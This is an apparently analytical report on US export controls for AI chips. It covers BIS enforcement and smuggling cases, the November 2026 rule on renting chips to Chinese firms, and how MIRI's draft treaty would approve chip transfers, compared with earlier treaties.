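If BIS used all 1,500 of its yearly checks for AI chips and its officers read 300 serial numbers on each visit, they would see 450,000 chips a year, about 2% of the roughly 20 million shipped by late 2025. A random sample of that size would be far more than enough to detect a problem if one chip in ten thousand were missing. But BIS has no complete list to sample from, so its officers visit buyers they already know about or suspect. More officers would help, but BIS would learn less from each additional visit than it could with a registry.

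Companies with assets in the United States have faced large penalties. BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology in the twelve months to May 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Most of this came from two American companies, neither of which smuggled AI chips. Applied Materials received a $252 million penalty for illegally shipping $126 million of chipmaking equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. Cadence, which makes chip design software, agreed to pay $95 million after admitting that employees had transferred technology to a Chinese university that the US government links to nuclear and military simulations.

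The Applied Materials penalty was twice the value of the goods, the most BIS can charge in a civil case of this size. Such a fine may not deter a smuggler. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, so $100 million of chips could bring a gain of $50–100 million before expenses. If officials detected a quarter of sales that size and always collected the maximum, fines would average $50 million across all sales, detected or not. Smuggling would just break even at the lower resale price and remain profitable at the higher one. Prison sentences of up to 20 years are a stronger threat, but only to people American authorities can arrest.

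### Which safeguards would have worked

| Case | Chip registry | Location check | Better vetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | Yes, if inspectors had made each chip prove its identity | Yes, because a replica cannot sign a request | Probably, but not by the seller alone |
| Megaspeed | Yes, it would have identified the missing chips by number | Only for chips switched on and connected | Probably, because capacity and ownership both raised questions |
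| Shanghai rack | Only if somebody had reported the move | Yes, or the lack of a reply would have led to a visit | Unclear without knowing who sold it on |
| Applied Materials | Possibly, with a register of machines | Timed signals do not apply | No, because the maker itself broke the rules |

The assessments in the Super Micro row assume that the allegations are true. A basic registry would have failed in that case, because the first buyer could have confirmed every delivery and then reported nothing more. The registry would have worked only if combined with the signature check, which the replica servers could not have passed.

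A registry might have been as useful to Megaspeed as to the investigators. Nvidia found 86,000 chips, then said it had found nearly all of the rest, but outsiders cannot tell whether it counted some twice or accepted chips from another owner. With a list of 136,000 serial numbers, an auditor could have matched each chip once and established whether all of them were accounted for. Timed signals would have worked less well, because chips stored in a warehouse cannot respond to them. Still, if 50,000 chips had stopped responding in one month, officials would have had a reason to visit the warehouses immediately.

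Officials can vet a buyer before the chips leave. Grunewald observes that in most of these cases a little-known company ordered far more chips than it had a clear use for, and still received them. An official can check whether an order is plausible by calculating how much power the chips need. The computers for a thousand H200s need about 1.2 megawatts, so the buyer should be able to name a building with that much power to spare. A buyer of the $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers would have failed this test in most of South-East Asia. The official also has to do the check independently of the seller, whose staff earn money from the sale and, in the Super Micro case, allegedly helped the buyer.

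A smaller order would pass more easily. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged two Americans and a Chinese national with conspiring to buy controlled chips in California and send them to China through Thailand, according to MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* (2026) puts the scale at 600 chips worth $170 million. At $283,000 each, about the price of an eight-chip server, these were probably 600 servers. Even 600 servers would need only about 6 megawatts, which many data centres could supply.

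The licence requirement of November 2026 lets BIS vet such orders in Thailand, Malaysia and three other countries. Rogelberg reports that Konstantin Pilz of the Center for Technology and Statecraft expects smugglers to respond by moving to Japan, Taiwan and Europe. Exporters generally need no licence to sell to local companies there, so BIS would not see the orders in advance. A location check would still work in those places because it tracks the chip itself, whatever country the order names.

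## Renting restricted chips across borders

The Malaysian company's 1,000 H200s could pass every location check while a customer in Shanghai used all of them. The customer would send programs and data, and receive the results, over the internet. Rogelberg reports that Jensen Huang told senators there was "largely no difference" between such remote access and having the chips. That is true of most AI work, but *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) names autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions as exceptions.

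### Why renting was lawful

Shipment controls apply when someone moves a chip or hands it over, but in a rental the owner keeps the chip and it stays in its rack. In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that its regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity through a cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A foreign company could likewise use a program on an American server, as long as it could not download the code.

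BIS could have limited rentals by attaching conditions to its licences for chips in foreign data centres. Tan writes that it historically did not, although under its January 2026 policy on H200s for China, BIS asks exporters to list certain remote users.

Chinese companies could therefore rent chips that they could not buy. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tan reports that in December 2025 Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for access to 15,000 B200s. That is $80,000 per chip, roughly twice the per-chip price of a Blackwell rack, though the rent also covers the building, electricity and staff. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) describes a similar deal in Norway, where a Singapore subsidiary of TikTok's creator, ByteDance, rented from the British company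 Nscale.

Renting also avoided limits on quantity. In May 2026, King noted in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that licences for H200 sales to China reportedly capped each customer at 75,000 chips, while rentals had no cap, even for Blackwells.

### The new licence requirement

The November 2026 rule added 15 C.F.R. § 744.24 to BIS's regulations. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer AI chips if the seller knows they will go into a data centre that supplies a significant amount of computing power to Chinese companies. It does not treat renting as an export.

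A seller counts as knowing something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true. Because the Bureau of Industry and Security requires ownership checks, a seller cannot protect itself by not asking. But the operator of a new data centre may order chips before it has found tenants, which leaves the seller little to investigate.

As with chip purchases, the rule depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered. The rule also covers indirect access, so a data centre cannot avoid it by renting to a reseller that serves a Chinese company.

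The threshold for significant computing power is 12,000,000 TPP, which equals about 758 H100s or 333 B200s. The B200s would fit in five standard racks and need about 0.6 megawatts. Meta trained the largest of its Llama 3.1 models, released in 2024, on more than 16,000 H100s, over 20 times the threshold. A cluster just below the threshold is therefore far too small to train a leading model in a reasonable time, but it can adapt an existing model or run one for many users.

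According to Morrison Foerster, data centres count together towards the threshold if their owner has networked them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore cannot stay under the threshold by dividing one such system between two buildings.

The table applies these tests to a Japanese cloud company with B200s. It assumes that BIS counts all of a data centre's Chinese customers together, as Morrison Foerster's description implies.

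| What the company rents to Chinese customers | Computing power (TPP) | Licence under § 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| 300 chips in Osaka to one customer | 10.8 million | No |
| 200 chips each to two customers in Osaka | 14.4 million | Yes |
| 200 chips in Osaka and 200 in Tokyo, run as one system | 14.4 million | Yes |
| 200 chips at each of two unconnected sites | 7.2 million per site | No |
| 1,000 chips in Osaka to recommend products in an online shop | 36 million | No, because recommender systems are exempt |
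| 1,000 chips at a subsidiary's data centre in Oregon | 36 million | No, because nobody exports the chips |

The duty continues after delivery. If the Osaka data centre first serves Japanese banks and later rents 400 of its chips to Tencent, it needs a licence at that point, even if it bought the chips second-hand from someone who never dealt with the original exporter. Building the chips into a Japanese server does not remove this requirement, because the *de minimis* allowance for small amounts of American content does not apply.

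BIS reviews these applications case by case, without the presumption of denial that applies to selling chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China. ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary therefore has a better chance of approval if it rents 1,000 B200s than if it buys them.

### Ninety days for existing services

Data centres that were already above the threshold when BIS published the rule must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or they "face future export restrictions". Applying by then is not enough. The procedure can itself take 90 days if the reviewing departments disagree and use all the time allowed for appeals, so an operator that applied on the first day could reach the deadline without an answer.

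Tan writes that Chinese customers have reserved much of South-East Asia's new capacity in contracts of five to seven years. A licence normally expires sooner, so an operator that gets one may have to apply again before its contract ends.

The threat of future restrictions matters most to a company that wants more chips. Nscale, for example, is growing and would struggle without Nvidia. But an operator that has filled its only building could continue for several years before its chips became outdated, unless American officials also used the wider penalties they have threatened, such as adding it to the Entity List.

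### How much computing power China rents

By August 2026, BIS was trying to find out how Chinese companies rented Nvidia chips abroad, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). The release of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model had drawn attention to the practice.

ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts China's remote access to computing power at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The article appeared in October, so the forecast predates the new rule. The 2026 figure is in the same range as the estimates of smuggled computing power, but renting could be done legally.

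The Center for Technology and Statecraft's December report estimates that 13% of China's remote access comes from data centres in the United States, which the new rule does not cover. According to Rogelberg, the report attributes most of that share to ByteDance, which it projects will be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips (range 10,000 to 200,000) from American cloud providers by the end of 2026. At the B200's TPP, 60,000 chips equal about 137,000 H100s. If that is most of the 13%, China's total remote access is equivalent to a little over 1 million H100s. This fits the ServerNews figure, but the match could be luck because the ByteDance range is so wide, and the two estimates may draw on the same data.

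Some of ByteDance's American rentals may be unrelated to developing AI in China. Rogelberg points out that the company still owns 19.9% of TikTok's US business.

Rogelberg also cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that large Chinese cloud companies will double their leasing of overseas data centres between 2026 and 2029. The ServerNews figures show much faster growth, but they measure computing power rather than leased space. Computing power can grow faster because each new generation of chips does more work in the same building.

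### Finding out who the customer is

The Norwegian deal shows how easily a customer's nationality can go unnoticed. Nscale's contract was with a company called Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, which provided 73% of its revenue in 2025. Morales reports that Nscale's filings to sell shares in the United States did not mention ByteDance directly, and that a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer. The deal did not break the export rules of the time. Spring's Singapore address would make no difference under § 744.24, because the company's ultimate parent is in China.

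That test works if someone can trace the parent company. Tan warns that anonymous shell companies can hide an owner and virtual private networks can hide a user's location. A start-up founded in Shanghai with no parent company may fall outside the licence requirement if it moves its headquarters to Singapore, even if its engineers stay in China.

Cloud providers are responsible for most of the checking. Their "know your customer" checks resemble those that banks make before opening an account, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* predicts that controls on American data centres will need them too. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, advises providers to prepare for closer customer verification and for records of individual transactions. Without reading a customer's data, a provider already knows who pays the bill, how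 many chips the customer has reserved and how much power those chips draw.

Those facts may not be enough to apply the exemption for commercial recommender systems, which choose what an online shop or social media app shows each user. ByteDance runs some of the largest recommender systems in the world, but it could also use the same B200s to train a language model. A provider might notice the change, because training a large model usually keeps thousands of chips busy together for weeks. But recommender systems need training too, and cloud providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, so the exemption relies heavily on customers to report their use truthfully.

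### Splitting the work

A Chinese developer could also rent 300 B200s from each of ten unrelated companies. It would have 3,000 chips with a combined TPP of 108 million, nine times the threshold, yet none of the data centres would need a licence.

Splitting chips among several sites slows training, because the chips must repeatedly exchange updates to the model and the internet is far slower than the cables inside a data centre. Developers are getting better at working around this. Splitting them has almost no drawback for running a finished model, since each site can hold its own copy and answer its own users.

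BIS could close this gap by setting a limit for each customer as well as each data centre. Tan suggests an audit whenever one renter passes a certain amount of computing power. Someone would have to add up the rentals from every provider, since Nscale cannot see what ByteDance rents from other providers. BIS would be the obvious choice, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found that BIS is already stretched by its work on hardware.

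### Were the earlier rentals legal?

The new rule includes statements by BIS about the legal status of earlier data centre projects, and Morrison Foerster calls some of them "significant but contestable". The projects' legal status matters because BIS can penalise past violations, whereas a company that only has to comply from now on can apply for a licence or change its customers.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) applies the 2023 licence requirement to chips that are "for" companies with a Chinese parent. Whether this covers chips rented to those companies may depend largely on how "for" is interpreted. If a Malaysian company bought 5,000 chips to fulfil a contract with Alibaba and had no other customer for them, an official could argue that the chips were for Alibaba from the start.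 The company could reply that it owned the chips, that Alibaba received only computing power, and that BIS had said twice that supplying computing power was not subject to its regulations.

The company seems to have the better argument, at least for ordinary rentals. BIS left its 2009 opinion in place for 17 years, and it probably would not have needed a new licence requirement if the old one already covered these deals. In the same guidance, issued in May 2026, BIS also told bona fide data centre operators that, "until further notice", they did not have to stop using their chips because of it. BIS has a stronger case when the customer chose the chips, paid for them in advance and controlled the building, because such a rental is close to a sale.

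### Is renting safer than selling?

The argument for renting is that the owner can monitor how the chips are used and cut off access. An H200 sold to a company in Shenzhen will work until it wears out, whatever that company does with it, whereas an operator renting out the same chip from Norway can end a customer's access in minutes. Tan notes that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act also lets the US government collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad, which could show how far Chinese developers have got.

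Cutting off access to rented chips is much more effective at stopping a customer from running a model than from training one. A trained model is a file, and once the customer has copied it to China, the operator cannot take it back. To stop a dangerous training run, officials would have to notice it and act within the weeks or months before it finished.

Monitoring is also least effective in the places where Chinese companies rent the most chips. If the 13% estimate is right, they get 87% of their remote access from data centres outside the United States. Foreign companies own many of these data centres, and American surveillance law does not give the US government the same access to them. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer to rent in other countries for this reason.

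There are also arguments against restricting rentals, even for people who want China to have less computing power. Data centres in South-East Asia might switch to Chinese chips to avoid the checks, though Tan adds that Chinese suppliers currently have few to export. Once Washington cuts off rentals, it can no longer use the threat of doing so as leverage. China can also retaliate, since it makes 93% of the world's magnets. Its Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures the day after BIS released the rule's text for public inspection, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), by contrast, the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, praised BIS for closing "dangerous export control loopholes".

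BIS has not restricted rentals inside the United States, the ones American agencies can watch most easily, because its powers depend on an export. The rule may now push more Chinese customers towards American providers. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access itself, wherever the chips are. The House passed it on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, but an earlier version stalled in the Senate, and the Act is not among the three export-control bills in the December defence bill. If it became law, BIS could license large American rentals instead of banning them, on condition that the provider reports who is using the chips and how many. This would preserve most of the intelligence value and let officials refuse the riskiest customers.

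## How approval under a treaty would work

Every approval described so far comes from a national government. Under MIRI's draft agreement, an international agency would authorise sales of AI chips, and the United States and China could each overrule it. Scher and colleagues wrote the draft to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The agreement would therefore limit both the states that join (Parties) and those that don't (non-Parties).

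The sales rules would help enforce a ban on large-scale training. With few exceptions, nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, and any training run above 10²² would need approval and monitoring. Inspectors can enforce those limits only if they know where the chips are, so the draft treaty covers chips from the factory onwards.

### Who would decide

An Executive Council would set policy, adopt the budget and approve inspections of suspicious sites. Its first members would be the United States and China, and MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, says they may remain the only members. The Council could act only by consensus. It would appoint a Director-General to run the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would authorise sales.

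Each Council member could veto any decision by the Technical Body, so an approval would stand only if neither the United States nor China vetoed it. Vetoing a refusal would not by itself allow a transfer of AI chips, because a Party would still need authorisation.

Other Parties would have much less power. The Council could invite some of them to its discussions, but an amendment would bind every Party as soon as the Council agreed on it. This would be a large concession for the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, whose companies make much of the world's chipmaking equipment and memory. The Dutch government already objects to the US government deciding what ASML may sell, and under the draft the Chinese government would decide too. Scher and colleagues leave room for more Council members and expect states to bargain over seats.

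### Article VI, clause by clause

Article VI, on production and sales, has seven paragraphs:

1. The Technical Body coordinates monitoring of every plant that makes AI chips or may be making them. Tracking starts when a factory fabricates the processor and the high-bandwidth memory. It continues through testing, packaging, assembly and sale until someone installs the chip in a declared facility.
2. If inspectors cannot track a plant's output, the plant must stop making AI chips until the Technical Body accepts its arrangements.
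3. Monitoring ends if the owner closes or converts the plant under supervision.
4. No Party may sell or transfer AI chips, or the equipment for making them, unless the Technical Body authorises and tracks the transfer.
5. No Party may send other advanced chips, or the equipment for making those, to a non-Party without the same authorisation.
6. Parties may trade those other chips and machines freely among themselves.
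7. The Council may limit how many AI chips factories make each year.

The second paragraph would give inspectors strong leverage, because a factory that refused them would lose all its AI business, at home and abroad.

The seventh is meant to slow breakout, an attempt by one country to build superintelligence before others can stop it. The limit would let owners replace old chips and expand modestly. If the world had 20 million AI chips and each lasted five years, replacements alone would take 4 million chips a year. But the Council would need consensus to set any production limit, so either the United States or China could block one. Al Ramiah and colleagues would instead give each producing country a quota and license its factories, an idea based partly on American production quotas for controlled drugs.

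Scher and colleagues also considered a ban on making any new AI chips. It would prevent diversion of new chips, but the world would lose whatever good those chips could do. Inspectors would still have to check that chip factories weren't making AI chips.

### Three defaults

| Goods | Within or between Parties | To a non-Party |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval | Presumption of denial |
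| Equipment for making AI chips | No presumption; the Council must reach consensus | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips and their equipment | No restriction under Article VI | Authorisation needed, with no stated presumption |

Equipment gets stricter treatment than chips because it lasts longer. Scher and colleagues worry most about a country that joins, builds up a chip industry with other Parties' machines and then leaves.

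The rule on equipment also covers sales inside a single country. Applied Materials would need Beijing's consent to sell a deposition machine to an AI chip factory in Arizona, and a Chinese toolmaker would need Washington's consent to supply SMIC.

The lighter rule for other chips is hard to apply to chipmaking machines, because the same etching machine can be used to make processors for cars or for AI. A factory could order machines for car chips, which would not require the Council's consent, and later use them to make AI chips. To prevent that, the Council would have to treat nearly all advanced equipment as AI equipment, so the lighter rule would apply to little of it.

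### Declared facilities

An approved chip would normally go to a declared facility, a data centre that its government has reported to the Technical Body and opened to inspectors. Outside declared facilities, no cluster could have more computing power or memory than 16 H100s, the limit set in the draft. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s would perform 10²² calculations in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. An H200 has the same computing power as an H100 but more memory, 141 gigabytes, so ten H200s would exceed the memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes.

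Companies could keep ownership of their chips, and most large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to move their chips into a monitored building and use them remotely. Inspectors would use cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared work to check what the chips were doing. If those methods could not rule out banned training, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

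This supervision would fill a gap in national export controls. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, these controls depend on officials being able to check end use and detect diversion after a sale, but do not give them the means to do so.

The timetable is inconsistent. Article V gives each Party 120 days to bring every cluster above the limit into declared facilities, but an appendix allows two years to find clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents.

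### 1,000 H200s for Malaysia

Suppose the United States and Malaysia have both joined the treaty, and the Malaysian company orders its 1,000 H200s. The table traces this purchase through the approval process and marks the details that the draft doesn't settle. Scher and colleagues expressly leave some of these to annexes, and the table labels them "annex". The draft has no provisions for the others, including deadlines, evidence and appeals, so negotiators would have to add them.

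| Step | Rule in the draft | Still unwritten |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the goods | The H200 meets the draft's definition of an AI chip | Precise definition (annex) |
| Track production | Monitoring from fabrication onwards | Which plants and stages count, and how to monitor them (annex) |
| Give notice | Parties notify the Technical Body at least 14 days ahead | What to submit, and whether a company can apply itself |
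| Decide | Presumption of approval | Deadline, effect of silence, evidence that defeats the presumption |
| Veto | The United States or China may object | Time limit, duty to give reasons |
| Ship | Both Parties coordinate route, custody and receipt; inspectors may watch | What happens to the approval if chips go missing |
| Install | Declared facility with continuous checks | Checks for this site, which the Technical Body would choose |
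| Appeal | No procedure for refused transfers | All of it |

The company would probably get its chips if it had a declared facility to put them in. Its parent company's nationality would not change the presumption, and it could rent the chips to Chinese customers as long as nobody used them for banned training.

Malaysia would have little recourse if something went wrong. The 14 days are a minimum notice period, so the Technical Body could take three months without breaking any rule. Malaysia's government could use the general dispute procedure, which requires another Party to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. An unresolved complaint goes to the Executive Council, whose members may have vetoed the sale.

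The draft also has no minimum order size, so even small transfers of AI chips would need approval. If factories made 10 million chips a year and sold them in lots of 1,000, and each lot changed hands three times before installation, the Technical Body would have 30,000 transfers to approve, or about 120 every working day. An annex could exempt small sales, but then someone would have to watch for buyers who combined several of them to avoid approval.

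### An EUV machine for South Korea

Suppose Samsung orders an EUV machine from ASML for an AI chip factory in South Korea, and South Korea and the Netherlands are both Parties. The Council would assess the risk that South Korea would divert the machine or leave the agreement. The sale would fail if either Council member withheld its consent, so having no presumption for or against approval would have much the same effect as a presumption of denial.

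China might refuse in order to help SMIC, which competes with Samsung for orders. That would be an improper reason under the draft, but no body other than the Council could review the decision, so a complaint from the Dutch government would go back to the Council.

Scher and colleagues leave the full list of machines to an annex. Negotiators would also need to set a deadline and agree on what counts as evidence of a plan to withdraw. Article VI covers sales and transfers but doesn't mention servicing or spare parts, which leaves unclear whether ASML's engineers could repair the machine without permission. The Council could face many decisions, since ASML alone sells hundreds of lithography machines a year and a factory needs many other kinds of equipment. It could delegate decisions on routine replacements to the Technical Body and keep its veto for the rest.

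Taiwan, where TSMC has most of its factories, is a harder case because China claims the island as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections without signing, as it does for nuclear materials. A declaration alone would not solve the trade problem, because Article VI has a presumption of denial for any buyer outside a Party state. A further arrangement would have to treat TSMC as if it were in a Party state. Even then, Beijing could block every new machine TSMC ordered for making AI chips. Taiwan's government would have good reason to resist giving China that power over the island's most important industry.

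### Chips for a country outside

If a university in a non-Party ordered 64 H100s for weather forecasting, the presumption of denial would apply, and the draft lists nothing that would overcome it. An approval would also be hard to reconcile with Article I, which reserves for Parties any chips that could lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. Sixty-four H100s are four times the limit for unmonitored clusters, so the university would at least have to accept inspectors.

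A non-Party could more easily rent chips in a Party's data centre, where inspectors would already be checking what the chips were used for. The draft allows this, though according to its notes, Parties could ban remote access for non-Parties if necessary.

Ordinary electronics could cause more trouble, because the draft defines advanced chips so broadly that nearly every phone contains one. Article VI does not specify whether it covers finished products that contain such chips. If it does, each shipment of phones to a non-Party would need authorisation, unless an annex exempted consumer goods.

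### Other designs

| Design | What needs approval | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Each transfer | The Technical Body, or the Council for equipment |
| Secure Chips Agreement | The importing country | An International AI Agency checks compliance; exporting countries refuse the rest |
| Shared list of restricted countries | Sales to listed countries | In effect, an international authority |
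| Shared control list | Each export | National agencies, under common rules |
| Global compute supply registry | Nothing | Nobody; governments use the records for their own decisions |

Belfield proposed the Secure Chips Agreement, under which an International AI Agency would set safeguards for frontier AI and members could not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that failed to comply. A country such as Malaysia would need only one finding that it complied, after which its companies could order chips without a treaty decision on each sale. This would take far fewer decisions than MIRI's system, but if one Malaysian company diverted its chips, the agency might have to choose between overlooking the diversion and cutting off the whole country.

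Belfield's plan and MIRI's also depend on different governments. Belfield's plan needs active participation only from the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies, probably without China. Such a group could form more easily because its members already cooperate on export controls, but it would leave China's own chip factories outside any limit. MIRI's draft would cover those factories from the start, though it requires the United States and China to agree first.

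Belfield argued in 2024 that the plan would not be purely hostile to China, because it would give China a way to obtain chips that American controls then blocked. That offer is now somewhat less attractive because exporters can apply to sell H200s to China without the Chinese government accepting any safeguards on AI development. Belfield also expected large buyers that had no effective regulation of frontier AI, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, to complain that the plan was unfair.

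The two kinds of shared list differ in how much power governments would give up. Scher and Thiergart describe members agreeing on which countries to restrict, which would in effect require an international licence for sales there. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an international council agree on the controlled chips, the classes of buyer and the quantities, while exporters would still apply to BIS or the Dutch trade ministry for licences. Governments would probably accept the second arrangement more readily. They could also each apply the common rules differently, as they do under the Wassenaar Arrangement, which Al Ramiah and colleagues use as their model.

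Their registry is even simpler. Chipmakers would report how many chips they made, what the chips could do and who bought them. National officials could then refuse a licence to an exporter whose reports looked suspicious, but the registry itself could not stop a sale.

Approval could also depend partly on the chip. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie discuss chips that could prove their owner was keeping to the conditions of a licence. Such chips would be useful to an honest company in a country with a smuggling problem. Under a treaty, both the United States and China would have to trust the mechanism, whereas for US export controls only the United States would need to.

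### Would this be enough?

Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would have been technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence if governments had adopted it in late 2025. In 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, asked how well such a system would work as the computing power needed for a violation fell. They divide the system's tasks into supervising declared chips, keeping new chips under control and finding hidden ones.

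Control of new chips remains effective even if a violation takes only 100 chips rather than 100,000, because inspectors track each chip individually and the process is much the same. Thieves would find it easier to steal 100, and at very low thresholds a country might manage to build a secret chip factory, but that factory would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied. Supervision of declared chips also remains effective at low thresholds, because an operator or inspector can always cut the power.

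Hidden chips are the main weakness of approval under a treaty. The table combines training times and deadlines from MIRI's draft with Koopmanschap and Barten's findings on satellite images.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Draft's target for finding the cluster | What a satellite would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | A very large site, hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Cooling towers or chillers too big for the building |
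| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Not assessed |

There is little evidence on how well satellites can detect data centres. Most of it comes from one computer program, which recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100s) in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but an owner may also try to hide a site, and the program's results are little guide to that case. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if their owners actively concealed them.

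The smallest site that satellites can reliably find is about 600 times larger than the limit of 16 H100s. To find sites between those sizes, Scher and colleagues rely mainly on each government to search its own territory with sales records, compulsory reports and interviews. This should work against a company hiding chips from its government, but not when the government is hiding them.

Foreign intelligence agencies and whistleblowers might then raise the alarm, and another Party could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the Council must first approve the visit by consensus, and the draft does not stop the United States or China from blocking an inspection on its own soil. Koopmanschap and Barten did not examine how the two countries would check each other.

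How much a hidden site matters depends on the threshold above which training is banned. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, would ban training only above 10²⁷ calculations. A secret cluster of 10,000 H100s would take more than three years to reach that threshold. But according to Scher and colleagues, better algorithms have historically cut the calculations needed for a given capability to about a third each year. After three years at that rate, the same cluster could reach the same capability in about six weeks. Their draft restricts AI research for this reason, though limits on research are harder to verify than chip counts.

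### Breakout

A country could also break out by expelling the inspectors and starting to train on the chips in its declared data centres. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a million H100s could do about 600 times the permitted amount of training in a week. Nobody knows how much training a superintelligence would need, so nobody can calculate how much time the other Parties would have to respond.

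Scher and colleagues accept that this is a drawback of letting AI chips exist. They estimate that if governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. They chose to keep the chips for their safe uses, and are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to act would be enough. Concentrating chips in a few sites helps because other countries can monitor those sites and, if necessary, disable them.

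The draft would let a Party respond with sanctions, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, military strikes. The Party would not need the Council's permission first, so neither the United States nor China could veto action against itself. The Council would review the action afterwards. Enforcement against either country would depend on whether the other was willing to attack a nuclear-armed state.

A Party that left openly would have to give 12 months' notice. During that time, it would have to place its large clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment under Council-approved control or destroy them under supervision. A country that left in order to use its chips would have little reason to comply.

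Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that they left out of the draft. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's clusters, or Parties could place important data centres in third countries. Factories could also build chips that stop working unless several Parties keep renewing a licence. Al Ramiah and colleagues think a firmware version of these licences could be ready within a year, but they rate its resistance to tampering as low. It might restrain a company, but a government determined to break out would have the resources to defeat it.

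### Countries that refuse to join

In a post on partial adoption, MIRI concedes that a pause cannot fully remove the danger unless it covers the whole world. A country outside the treaty could try to build superintelligence itself, or let a company from a member state do forbidden work on its territory. Even a few leading researchers who moved there could make a large difference. Companies based there could undercut competitors that had to pay for compliance, which would give those competitors a reason to lobby against joining.

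MIRI's main reply is that a country without chips can do little. If the United States, China and their close allies joined, it would be virtually impossible for anyone else to make state-of-the-art AI chips, and chips already outside the coalition would gradually break down or become outdated. Members would get access to its data centres, and poorer members would get help with costs. Countries that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services and, if they pursued superintelligence, sanctions or sabotage.

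The point about ageing chips is only partly convincing. An outdated chip may be too expensive to run commercially, but a government can still train a model on it. If a non-Party had 100,000 H100s and a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, it would have about 59,000 left after five years. MIRI seems to recognise the problem, since it says it is vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join.

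The treaty's effect also depends on whether China joins. If it stayed out, it would still have Huawei's designs, SMIC's factories and CXMT's memory, and the presumption of denial would amount to a wider version of today's export controls. Research outside the coalition could also reduce the number of chips needed, although MIRI expects that a country with few chips would take many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage. MIRI concludes that partial adoption "is not a deal-breaker", which is reasonable if the countries that stay out have few chips and cannot make more, but not if one of them has its own supply chain.

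## How earlier treaties approved transfers of controlled goods

Since the 1920s, governments have used treaties to control trade in goods that are useful but dangerous. Most of these treaties leave the decision on each sale to national officials. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, however, a group of seven countries and then the UN Security Council had to approve individual orders. This approval system is closer to MIRI's draft than any other that has operated.

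| Goods | Who approves a sale | Time limit | If nobody answers | Sales to non-Parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Exporting government | None | National law decides | Only if inspectors can check the material |
| Chemicals | Exporting government | 30 days' notice for the most dangerous | The sale goes ahead | Banned for two of three classes |
| Iran's nuclear-related imports | Seven-country group, then the Security Council | Usually 35 working days in all | The sale goes ahead | Not relevant, since Iran was the only buyer |
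| Narcotic drugs | Both governments | None | No shipment | Allowed, within a yearly limit |
| Ozone-depleting substances | National licensing offices | None | No shipment | Banned, unless the country meets the same limits |

### Nuclear goods

Under Article III.2 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, a member may supply a country without nuclear weapons with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" to make or use it, only if the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can inspect the material. The exporting government judges whether the buyer meets this condition.

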